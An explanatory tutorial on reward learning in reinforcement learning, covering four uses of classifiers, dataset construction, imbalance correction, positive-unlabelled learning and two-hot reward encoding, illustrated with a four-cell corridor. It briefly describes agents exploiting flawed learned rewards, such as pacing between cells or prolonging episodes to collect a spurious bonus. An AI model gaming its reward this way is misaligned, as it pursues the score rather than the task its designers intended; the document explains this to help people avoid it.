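# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and treating reward prediction as classification

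## Reward functions, demonstrations and what is being classified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Textbook problems supply this rule, but in practice people often cannot write it and turn to data instead. The data may be records of an expert doing the task, or steps of past experience scored by the environment or a person. Learning a reward function this way often involves a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes and gives each class a probability. Researchers use "classification" for four different tasks here, and a probability of 0.9 means something different in each.

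### States, actions and the long run

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. When the agent takes an action, it moves to a next state, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step (state, action, next state) is a transition, and an episode is a sequence of transitions from start to end. The reward function can assign a number to a state, to an action taken in a state, or to a whole transition (Mu and Su, 2023, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*).

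A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A random policy gives each action a probability. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. If an episode gives rewards r0, r1 and r2, its discounted total is r0 + gamma × r1 + gamma² × r2, where gamma, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At gamma = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at gamma = 1 all rewards count equally. Keeping gamma below 1 also keeps the total finite when an episode never ends, provided the rewards are bounded (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

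A reward scores a single step, and a step with no reward may still be the right one if it leads to rewards later. The Q-function takes those later rewards into account. Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It satisfies the recursive Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals the reward for the step plus gamma times the expected Q-value of the policy's next action. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy can act well without further planning by picking the action with the highest value in each state. The distinction between reward and Q-value matters here because some researchers treat a classifier's scores as rewards and others treat them as Q-values.

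### A corridor with four cells

A corridor with cells numbered 1 to 4 illustrates the difference. The agent starts in cell 1 and can go left or right; going left from cell 1 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives 0, and gamma is 0.9. An expert always goes right and receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a discounted total of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

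The Q-values below assume that the agent goes right after its first action, as the expert does.

| Cell | Reward for right | Reward for left | Q-value of right | Q-value of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

Going left from cell 3, for instance, gives no immediate reward and puts the agent in cell 2, where following the expert's route is worth 0.9, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In cells 1 and 2, the reward function gives the same reward for going left or right. Only the Q-values favor going right, because they include the discounted future reward from cell 4. Someone who sees the expert go right in cell 1 and concludes that the step itself is rewarded has the reward wrong, even though they have the policy right.

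### Why anyone would learn a reward

The corridor is a useful example because its true reward takes one line to write and requires no data, so any learned reward can be checked against it. Reward functions for real tasks are harder to write. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even getting a robot to put a peg in a hole using camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. Walking and driving are harder still to score with a formula, though people do both without much trouble.

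Reward functions are hard to write partly because the robot has to perceive whether the task is done. The rule "give a reward of 1 when the book is on the shelf" is easy to state, but a robot that receives only pixels needs some way to tell where the book is. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier projects that had to install thermal cameras to track fluids, or accelerometers to tell whether a door was open, just to compute a reward. Each new task needs its own equipment. People also leave things out when they write rewards. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit a carelessly written reward in ways its designer did not want, and suggest that demonstrating the task is sometimes easier or safer than encoding it. Some of what an expert knows is also hard to put into words, let alone code. *Physical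 AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

### Two kinds of evidence

A demonstration is a record of an expert doing the task, normally the states and the actions the expert took in them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that demonstration datasets do not include the reward. Some methods also need the next state, so that each entry is a full transition. Reinforcement learning uses experience that includes an observed reward for every step, a number recorded from the environment or supplied by a person. Here is the expert's single walk down the corridor in both forms.

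| Step | As a demonstration | As a reward-labelled transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1, right, cell 2 | cell 1, right, cell 2, reward 0 |
| 2 | cell 2, right, cell 3 | cell 2, right, cell 3, reward 0 |
| 3 | cell 3, right, cell 4 | cell 3, right, cell 4, reward 1 |

The tables differ by one column, but they support different inferences. The demonstration is evidence about reward only if the expert was trying to collect it and was reasonably good at doing so. Given that assumption, the three steps suggest that going right leads to reward, but they don't show where the reward is given, and many different reward functions would explain the same walk. The reward-labelled table shows where the reward is given, at least for these three steps, without any assumption about who was walking. A random step from cell 2 back to cell 1, recorded with its reward of 0, is as good a data point as any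 of the expert's. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, used a controller that acted at random to gather such data. Their environments resemble the corridor, with a reward of 0 at every step until the agent reaches a single goal and the episode ends.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) sorts reward-learning methods by the supervision they use. Supervised regression is enough when each time step has a reward label, but if there are only demonstrations, the task is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour. Behaviour cloning also uses demonstrations but skips the reward function, training a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Language-model developers call this supervised fine-tuning, where the demonstrations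 are example answers that the model learns to reproduce. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) observe in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that supervised fine-tuning leaves no explicit objective to inspect or optimise later.

### Predicting a number or predicting a class

Supervised learning fits a model to examples whose answers are known. In regression the answer is a number, and the usual error measure is squared error, (observed value − predicted value)², averaged over the examples. In classification the answer is one of a fixed set of classes, and the usual measure is cross-entropy, −log(probability the model gave to the correct class), also averaged over the examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists both among the standard choices. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains that minimising cross-entropy means choosing the model that makes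 the observed classes most probable.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. For a step with a reward of 1, a regression model that predicts 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and a classifier that gives the class "reward 1" a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.36, using natural logarithms. If both outputs drop to 0.01, the squared error rises only to 0.98, while the cross-entropy rises to 4.6 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

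Most two-class classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it into a probability p. The raw score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. Log-odds come up repeatedly in reward learning because they can take any value, as a reward can, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

The choice between regression and classification depends on the modeller as much as on the data. *Maximum entropy exploration in contextual bandits with neural networks* (2022) describes a network that estimates reward and can be trained with squared error in general, or with cross-entropy when the reward is binary. Behaviour cloning can also be either regression or classification. Gammelli and colleagues introduce it as regression, which suits a robot whose actions are continuous, such as motor forces. It is classification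 when there is a short list of possible actions, such as left and right.

### Four tasks under one name

The four tasks differ in their sets of classes. For each kind of classifier, the table lists the data it needs and the correct labels, in order, for the expert's three steps in the corridor.

| Model | Classes | Data needed | Labels for the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action classifier | the available actions | demonstrations | right, right, right |
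| Discriminator | expert, learner | demonstrations and the learner's own behaviour | expert, expert, expert |
| Success classifier | success, failure | states or episodes that someone has judged | failure, failure, success |
| Reward-value classifier | reward values or ranges | transitions with observed rewards | 0, 0, 1 |

An action classifier receives a state and predicts what the expert does there. In cell 2 of the corridor, it predicts whether the expert goes left or right, and a well-trained model will put nearly all its probability on right. That probability describes what the expert usually does, but not whether doing it earns reward. An expert who always walked left into the wall would be just as easy to predict. Used on its own, an action classifier is a cloned policy. *Physical AI* gives the training objective for behaviour cloning as the negative log-probability of the demonstrated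 actions, which is exactly cross-entropy when the list of actions is finite.

Getting a reward function from a classifier that predicts the expert's actions takes a further step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, by Klein, Geist and colleagues, treats the classifier's score for each action as a Q-value and constructs the score so that its learned parameters also define a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the stages more clearly, using classification to estimate the expert's policy and then regression to recover a reward from it. The regression stage needs the next states as well as the actions, since a reward has to account for where each action leads.

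A discriminator cannot learn from demonstrations alone, because every example would have the same label. It needs a second collection of behaviour, from the learner (the agent in training), so that it can classify each step as the expert's or the learner's. Suppose the learner picks left and right at random. It might step from cell 2 back to cell 1, which the expert never does, so the discriminator can safely label that step as the learner's. But the learner will also sometimes go right from cell 1, as the expert does. The same step then appears under both labels, and no model can get both right. If the step makes up an equal share of the two collections, the best prediction is a probability of one half that it came from the expert.

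A discriminator's output measures how much more typical a piece of behaviour is of the expert than of the current learner, so the correct answer changes as the learner improves, even if the corridor and the expert stay the same. The correct label in the other three tasks doesn't depend on who is being trained. A common way to turn the output into a reward is to take its log-odds. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) does this, giving a positive reward to state-action pairs that look like the expert's and a negative reward to those that look like the learner's. Wiliński and colleagues apply a discriminator to whole answers from a language model, separating example answers from the model's own.

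Success classifiers judge outcomes instead of comparing behavior with an expert's. In the basic method, as Singh and colleagues describe it, a user supplies states labeled as successes or failures, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the state. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability of success. They argue for this method on the grounds that people can often tell whether a result is right even when they could not write a program to check it. Mu and Su describe getting labels from recorded attempts instead, with goal images taken from attempts that succeeded and negative examples from attempts that failed.

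In the corridor, the classifier labels each state by whether it shows the task completed. The correct label is success for cell 4 and failure for the rest, regardless of who walked there or by what route. "Probability of success" here means the probability that the current state shows success, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast. An agent in cell 3 is one step from the goal and certain to get there if it follows the expert, yet the correct label for cell 3 is failure. Singh and colleagues report that log-probabilities from such classifiers often rise smoothly as a robot approaches its goal, which gives training some guidance along the way. The labels don't guarantee this, since a perfect classifier for the corridor would score cells 1 and 3 alike.

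Only a reward-value classifier learns from observed rewards. It estimates the probability of each possible value or range for a step's reward. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected reward, so a step with a 0.8 chance of a reward of 1 and a 0.2 chance of a reward of 0 has an expected reward of 0.8. The classes are often coarse. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) works with Atari games, whose scores vary widely from game to game, and reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1 before predicting it. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses positive, negative and neutral classes, on the reasoning that these should be easier to learn than the exact amount. Such classes group large gains with small ones. The labels can also come from people. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023),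 users place short segments of behaviour into rating classes, and the model estimates the probability that a person would choose each class.

The success classifier and the reward-value classifier both separate the corridor's last step from the first two. They agree only because finishing is the sole source of reward in this world. If cell 2 held a coin worth 0.2, the expert's first step would be rewarded, but cell 2 would still count as a failure.

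## Building a dataset from demonstrations and reward-labelled transitions

All four kinds of classifier learn from recorded behaviour, so the first choice is whose behaviour to record. An expert makes few mistakes for the classifier to learn from, while a random controller makes plenty. Random actions are good enough in a four-cell corridor, but a robot arm moving at random will almost never stack one cube on another, so its data would contain almost no rewards. One solution is to record a policy at several stages of its training. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, gathered reward-labelled data for simulated robots this way, from the first random attempts to the finished policy. Another is to run a partly competent policy and keep every episode. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, ran a pretrained robot-control model on 85 simulated tasks and kept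 all 124,354 episodes, about 70% of which were failures.

### What a record holds

Minari, a library of reinforcement-learning datasets, uses a typical record format. Each episode has an identifier and lists of observations, actions, rewards and two end-of-episode flags, and can include extra information from the environment (Farama Foundation, *Dataset Standards*). An observation is what the agent perceives of the state, such as a camera image. The expert's walk down the corridor looks like this in Minari's format:

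| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| observations | cell 1, cell 2, cell 3, cell 4 |
| actions | right, right, right |
| rewards | 0, 0, 1 |
| terminations | no, no, yes |
| truncations | no, no, no |

According to the Farama Foundation's *EpisodeData*, the format stores both the first and last observations, so a three-step episode has four observations. To rebuild the third transition, a program takes the third observation, action and reward, and uses the fourth observation as the next state. An off-by-one error here attaches the reward of 1 to the wrong step without stopping training.

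Termination means that the task itself ended, as when the agent enters cell 4. Truncation means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the recording short. The difference matters for Q-values because no reward can follow a termination, but more might have followed a truncation. A dataset with a single "done" flag records both the same way, so a time limit looks like a point after which no reward is possible.

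Demonstrations without rewards can be stored in the same file as reward-labelled steps, as long as missing rewards are marked as missing. Filling them in with 0 would label those steps as having earned no reward. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit "none" for failed robot episodes whose progress nobody has scored. Zhao and colleagues mask uncertain labels field by field, so those labels don't affect the loss but the rest of the record still contributes.

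The format also decides whether anyone can extend the data later. *Minari* (2026) compares the main options. RLDS requires the TensorFlow library, which most current reinforcement-learning code doesn't otherwise need. The older D4RL datasets came from simulator versions that nobody maintains any more, so researchers cannot regenerate them exactly. This hampers reward learning, because the usual way to fix a bad reward model is to go back to the same environment and record the mistakes that the first dataset lacked.

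### How much history the model needs

A single camera image often leaves out something the reward depends on. An image of an open gripper above a table could show a robot that has just dropped a cup or one that has yet to pick it up. The usual fix is to give the model several frames. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained their agent, UNREAL, to predict the next reward from three recent frames.

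Zhao and colleagues tested how the number of input frames affects their reward model, which takes the current frame and others spaced evenly over the episode so far. The probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.992 with 4 frames, 0.995 with 8 and 0.997 with 12. The time per prediction rose from 90 to 148 to 215 milliseconds, and they chose to use 8 frames.

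The label for a given moment should depend only on what had happened by then, because the finished reward model will have to score behaviour as it unfolds. Zhao and colleagues impose this rule on their annotators. Episode length can leak the label more subtly. In the simulated data from *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020), an episode stops 20 steps after the robot solves the task, or at 400 steps if it never does, so a classifier given only the length could identify most of the successes. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so that their model cannot use length as a stand-in for quality.

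### Splitting by episode

If the test set were made of randomly chosen steps, each test frame would have a near-copy in the training set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A model could then score well by memorising the training data. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues assign whole episodes to the training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. Their annotated subset has 464,857 scored moments from 29,500 episodes, and the number of episodes better indicates how much independent evidence it contains.

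Splitting the data by episode tests whether the model works on new attempts at familiar tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model for unfamiliar tasks, so in *RoboReward* they split by task description, with no instruction appearing on both sides of the split.

### Rare rewards

If 1 transition in 100 earns a reward, a model that always predicts "no reward" is right 99% of the time. Konyushkova and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing between reward classifiers, and found that neither accuracy nor recall (the share of true successes that a classifier finds) worked for making the choice. They instead used precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, and scores that combine precision with recall.

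Imbalance also hurts training, because the data contain few examples of what the model most needs to recognise. Jaderberg and colleagues divided UNREAL's stored experience into rewarded and unrewarded sequences and drew equally from both. The predictor, which classified rewards as positive, negative or zero, therefore trained on data in which half the sequences ended in a reward. Balancing the data this way distorts the predictor's probabilities, but it did no harm in UNREAL because the agent never used the predictions as rewards or values. They served only to shape the visual features that the predictor shared with the rest of the network.

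A modeller who wants to use the output as a reward has to correct for the distortion caused by balancing the data. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 transitions, of which 100 are rewarded. A balanced set would contain all 100 rewarded transitions and a random 100 of the other 9,900, so each unrewarded transition in it represents 99 in the original. If the model gives a group of similar transitions a reward probability of 0.9, and this is correct for the balanced data, then the group has 9 rewarded transitions for every unrewarded one in that data. In the original data, the group has 9 rewarded transitions for every 99 unrewarded ones, so the true probability is 9 / 108, or about 0.083.

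The general rule uses odds, a probability divided by its complement:

original odds = predicted odds × (odds of reward in the original data / odds of reward in the resampled data)

Here the odds are 9 × (1/99) / 1 = 0.091, which is again a probability of 0.083. A balanced model has to predict 0.99 for the actual probability of a reward to reach 0.5. The rule assumes random sampling within each class.

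The correction subtracts log 99, about 4.6, from every prediction's log-odds. This keeps the predictions in the same order, so a modeller who only wants to rank transitions can skip it. But if the predicted probability is used as a reward, skipping the correction makes the expected reward for the group above 0.9 instead of 0.083. If the log-odds are used instead, every step carries a bonus of 4.6, which an agent can collect repeatedly by making the episode last longer.

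Weighting the loss has the same effect as resampling. Liang and colleagues treat only the final frame of a demonstration as a success and give these rare successes extra weight in each training batch. Their model's success probabilities therefore need the same kind of correction, with the weights in place of the sampling rates.

### Labels for whole episodes

The correction assumes that every step has a reward label. Often we know only that an episode succeeded. Konyushkova and colleagues tested how well a reward function can be learned from such coarse labels, using a simulated robot arm with four tasks: putting an object in a box, inserting one, sliding one and stacking a banana. The true reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for learning the reward. The researchers hid the true rewards except for a small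 set of labels, trained a classifier to predict the reward at each step, used it to score the recorded episodes, and trained a policy on the scored episodes without further interaction.

An episode label doesn't show when the success happened. The crudest way to label individual steps is to give every step of a demonstration a 1 and every step of the other episodes a 0. The expert's walk down the corridor then gets 1, 1, 1, and the first two labels are wrong. Konyushkova and colleagues instead label the steps of a demonstration 0 up to a cut-off and 1 after it. A cut-off after the second step gives the corridor its correct labels, but all demonstrations share one cut-off, so it comes too early in slow ones and too late in fast ones. To correct these errors, the researchers split the data in two, train a classifier on each half, have each classifier relabel the half it did not train on, and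 repeat with the new labels. Swapping halves keeps a classifier from relearning mistakes it has memorised.

With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, this method was among the best on all four tasks, and in several cases it scored close to a policy trained on the true rewards. Behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations scored between one third and two thirds as high as that policy.

They also tried step-by-step labels on far fewer demonstrations, between 16 and 47 per task. A classifier trained on those alone was erratic and sometimes led to policies no better than behaviour cloning. Adding the unlabelled episodes, with every step marked 0, brought the policies close to the score of those trained on the true reward, and using eight times as many labels made little difference. They consider step labels unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but worth the effort with 20 to 50.

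Marking every unlabelled step as 0 works, which is surprising because the researchers annotated only about 1 in 128 successful episodes. For each annotated success, about 127 others were therefore treated as failures. The method probably works because episodes stop 20 steps after success, so most of the zeros are correct even in a successful episode.

The method needs more annotation than the size of its training set suggests. To choose among their trained classifiers, the researchers annotated another 59 to 101 validation episodes per task, more than the step-labelled training set contained. The result is also less general than it looks, because their policy-learning algorithm partly copies the recorded actions, which protects it from a poor reward. A different algorithm, D4PG, failed to produce a useful policy on any task with a learned reward, though it reached reasonable scores on two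 of them with the true rewards.

### When nobody has labelled the failures

Hidden successes are more harmful when they make up a large share of the unlabelled data, because much of the same behaviour then appears under both labels, as it does when training a discriminator. Positive-unlabelled learning addresses this by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures in a known proportion.

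Let D be the classifier's estimated probability of success and eta the share of successes in the unlabelled data. With labelled failures, the loss would be:

eta × (average of −log D over successes) + (1 − eta) × (average of −log(1 − D) over failures)

There are no labelled failures, so the second term has to come from somewhere else. Averaging −log(1 − D) over the unlabelled data gives the wanted failure term plus eta times the same average over successes. The demonstrations are examples of successes, so the modeller can estimate the unwanted part from them and subtract it:

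eta × (average of −log D over demonstrations) + (average of −log(1 − D) over unlabelled data) − eta × (average of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations)

For example, suppose half the unlabelled states are successes, and the classifier assigns a success probability of 0.9 to successes and 0.1 to failures. If every unlabelled state is labelled a failure, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 for each success and −log 0.9 = 0.105 for each failure, so the average is 1.20. Subtracting half of 2.30 leaves 0.05, which is the loss from the failures alone, weighted by their share of one half.

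Because of the subtraction, a large neural network that memorises the demonstrations can push the last two terms far below zero, even though the quantity they estimate is never negative. Xu and Denil therefore set a minimum for those two terms, at or slightly below zero.

The method depends on eta, the assumed share of successes in the unlabelled data, and the true share is unknown. If the true share is 0.5 and the modeller sets eta to 0.2, then for states that look like successes, the loss puts a weight of 0.2 on "success" and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on "failure". The best prediction is 0.4, so the classifier labels every success a failure. Xu and Denil saw this effect on a task in which a simulated arm lifts a toy banana. Low settings made the classifier reject everything, high settings made it accept everything, and 0.5 worked best. Their unlabelled data came from the learner's own behaviour,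 so the true share rises as the policy improves, but they kept eta fixed and left a principled way of choosing it to later work. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same loss on a fixed dataset and also sets eta to 0.5 throughout. The derivation also assumes that the hidden successes resemble the demonstrations. If the learner finds a different way to succeed, the subtraction won't remove those successes from the failure term.

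The positive-unlabelled loss did well even with a fixed eta. Xu and Denil compared it with an ordinary classifier that counted all of the learner's behaviour as failure. On a simple walking task, both led to near-expert policies. On lifting, with 50 demonstrations, the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and came close to the expert. On stacking cubes, with 200 demonstrations, it did much better than the ordinary classifier but fell short of the expert. During training on the lifting task, the ordinary classifier began to reject expert demonstrations it had not trained on, while the positive-unlabelled one kept accepting them.

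### Coverage

Positive-unlabelled learning can find unmarked failures only if the dataset contains some. Expert transitions alone give a reward model no examples of mistakes. In the corridor, a model whose predictions depend only on the starting cell can fit the expert's three steps perfectly by predicting 0, 0 and 1 for cells 1, 2 and 3. It also predicts a reward of 1 for going left from cell 3, and nothing in the data contradicts this. An agent trained on this reward would maximise its return by stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2. Starting from cell 3, this is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, compared with 1 for finishing. A single recorded step left from cell 3, with its reward of 0, would have ruled the model out.

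Coverage is how far the training data include the states and actions on which the reward will later be used. The same dataset can cover one policy well and another badly. Similarly, Mu and Su say that the episodes recorded for learning a model of an environment should be as varied as possible and need not be optimal.

Xu and Denil adapted their method to detect states that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. They train a second classifier with the reward-labelled states as positives and the learner's experience as unlabelled data, and it estimates the probability that a state resembles those the reward model was trained on. When that probability is 0.5 or less, the agent receives a reward of 0 instead of the model's prediction. On lifting, policies trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, and clearly better than those trained on the reward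 model without the check. The check requires rewards that are never negative, so that 0 is the worst case. It keeps the agent near states similar to the labelled ones and provides no information about whether other states have high rewards.

Recent work on robots tries to broaden the examples a reward model draws on. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models built mainly from successful demonstrations or general-purpose vision-language models. They measured how often each model ranked two real robot attempts in the same order as human evaluators, where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing objects but only 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools, where a robot can seem to make progress while doing the job badly. They then gave one model examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Videos raised its score by about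 8% on simple tasks, and videos with step-by-step scores raised it by about 10% on the hardest. The examples came from the tasks under test, so the gain on a new task may be smaller. They also argue that uncertainty estimates cannot replace examples of failure, because measuring how often a model wrongly approves of failures requires failures to test it on.

Real failures are expensive to collect, so Lee and colleagues make artificial ones from videos of successes. They either change the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes an example of failing to clean the pot, or cut the video off before the task is done. Adding these examples to the training data reduced their smaller model's average error on a five-point progress scale from 1.450 to 0.845. But the improvement came entirely from test data that they had built largely by the same procedure, with people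 checking the labels. On attempts by real policies, scored by people, the error was 0.797 without the artificial failures and 0.806 with them. The training data already included real failures of that kind, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial failures can replace them.

Liang and colleagues make use of unscored failed episodes by training the model to prefer a successful episode to a failed one. On robots and scenes outside the training data, adding failed episodes raised the agreement between the model's ranking of episodes and the true order from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score on a test that used only successful videos barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.94, so testing a reward model on demonstrations alone will miss most of what failure data contribute.

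Recording what went wrong also helps. Zhao and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks. A learned reward for progress and success gave an average success rate of 40.0%, no better than the 40.8% from the simulator's end-of-episode reward. Adding penalties for predicted types of failure raised the success rate to 50.6%. A vision-language model drafted the failure labels, which agreed with a human reference 82% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between two people.

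More failure data can make a reward model worse. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, adapted the reward model of Liang and colleagues with failures from four sources: a robot arm that an operator guided by hand, an existing policy's attempts, videos of people failing at the task, and simulation. On three real tasks, the average success rate of the trained policies rose from 40% with the unadapted reward to between 60% and 73%. The hand-guided failures worked best but took the most effort to collect, and the other sources did nearly as well. Adapting on ten policy attempts per task improved the model's scores on held-out robot episodes, but adapting on twenty made them worse than with no adaptation. Training also ran longer on the larger sets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra data from that of the extra training.

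## Predicting observed rewards: regression and classification

Given transitions labelled with rewards, one can train a reward model by regression, using squared error, or by classification, using cross-entropy. If each transition always earns the same reward and there are plenty of examples, either model can reproduce the labels. The choice matters more when rewards are random, rare or very different in size.

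### One random reward

Suppose a transition gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A regression model predicts a single number c for it, and the average squared error over many recordings is 0.1 × (10 − c)² + 0.9 × c². This error is 10 at c = 0, 9 at c = 1 and 10 at c = 2. The minimum is at 1, the mean reward, although no recording of the transition has a reward of 1. As Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stop Regressing*, the best prediction under squared error is always the mean of the target for that input.

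A classifier with one class per reward value minimises cross-entropy by matching the observed frequencies. It learns a probability of 0.9 for a reward of 0 and 0.1 for a reward of 10, which gives a mean of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both models therefore give the same expected reward, which is all a standard agent needs, because it maximises expected total reward. The classifier also shows that the reward is random, which would matter to a designer who wanted a cautious agent.

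The agreement depends on averaging over the classes. Taking the most likely class instead gives a reward of 0, so an agent trained on that prediction gets no reward for reaching a transition worth 1 on average. Regression can fail in the same way if it minimizes absolute error. For a prediction c between 0 and 10, the average absolute error on this transition is 0.1 × (10 − c) + 0.9 × c, which is lowest at c = 0.

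A sign classifier predicts only whether the reward is positive, negative or zero, so it also loses the size of the reward. The table compares the gamble with two other transitions.

| Transition pays | Squared error learns | Value classifier learns | Likeliest value | Sign classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 1 | 0.9 for "0", 0.1 for "10" | 0 | 0.1 for "positive" |
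| 1 with probability 0.1, else 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 for "0", 0.1 for "1" | 0 | 0.1 for "positive" |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 for "1" | 1 | 1 for "positive" |

The sign classifier gives the same output for a 10% chance of a reward of 10 as for a 10% chance of a reward of 1, though the first has ten times the expected reward.

### When rewards are 0 or 1

If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and p is the probability of a reward of 1, the expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A classifier's predicted probability for the class "1" can therefore serve as the expected reward if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the transitions it gives a probability of 0.3 have a reward of 1. If the training data was resampled to balance the classes, the predicted probabilities need correcting first.

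Squared error and cross-entropy have their minimum at the same prediction, but they differ in how strongly they correct a mistake. Suppose both models convert a raw score into a probability p, and the observed reward is r. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is p − r for cross-entropy and 2(p − r) × p(1 − p) for squared error. When a model gives a probability of 0.01 to a reward that then occurs, the slopes are −0.99 and about −0.02, so cross-entropy pushes the score up roughly fifty times as hard. A regression model that outputs an unrestricted number c avoids this weakness because its slope is 2(c − r), but that slope has the drawback of growing with the size of the reward.

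### Coarse classes

Classifying rewards by sign was an early way to keep large rewards from dominating training. UNREAL's reward predictor did this, although Jaderberg and colleagues noted that squared error would also be feasible. In one of their mazes, an apple gives a reward of 1 and the goal gives 10, but both fall in the positive class. UNREAL never used its predictions as rewards, but an agent that did would get the same reward for an apple as for the goal.

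Coarse classes can still produce a usable reward if someone decides what each class is worth. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have a user label individual transitions as good, neutral or unsafe. They train several neural networks to predict the label with cross-entropy and average the networks' probabilities. The reward is then:

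reward = P(good) × value of good + P(neutral) × value of neutral + P(unsafe) × value of unsafe

The designer fixes the three values in advance. With values of 1, 0 and −1, a transition with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has a reward of 0.5. Changing the value of "unsafe" to −10 makes the reward −1.3, so the agent would avoid a transition it previously sought. The labels contain no information about which value is right.

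The users in these experiments were programs that read the correct label from a known reward function. In a navigation task with a trap, the method generated hypothetical transitions for the user to label, including some in places the agent would rarely reach in training. The resulting reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Models trained on behaviour recorded in the training environment detected no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. All of these reward models were classifiers, so the comparison shows the benefit of better coverage but not whether classification helped. Reddy and colleagues used classes to simplify the experiments and make labelling easier, and they note that a regression model could replace the classifier.

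### Spreading a reward over neighbouring bins

Many environments have too many reward values for one class each. A modeller could divide the range into bins and assign each reward to the nearest one, but that rounds 3.7 up to 4. Two-hot encoding avoids the rounding error by dividing the label between the two nearest bins. For a reward r between neighbouring bins at a and b:

weight on b = (r − a) / (b − a)

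weight on a = (b − r) / (b − a)

If the bins are at whole numbers, a reward of 3.7 is represented by a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4, since 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7. The network learns to predict these weights with a cross-entropy loss. Its predicted reward is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The example of 3.7 comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. On Atari games MuZero uses 601 bins, at the whole numbers from −300 to 300. It first compresses each reward x with the function

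h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

so that the bins can represent rewards of up to about 58,700. To read off a prediction, MuZero averages over the bins and then reverses the compression. For random rewards this order gives the wrong mean. A reward of 10 compresses to 2.33, so the gamble on 10 has an average compressed reward of 0.233, which converts back to 0.52 instead of 1. A planner using this prediction would prefer a certain reward of 0.6 to a gamble worth 1 on average. The bias disappears when the reward is certain.

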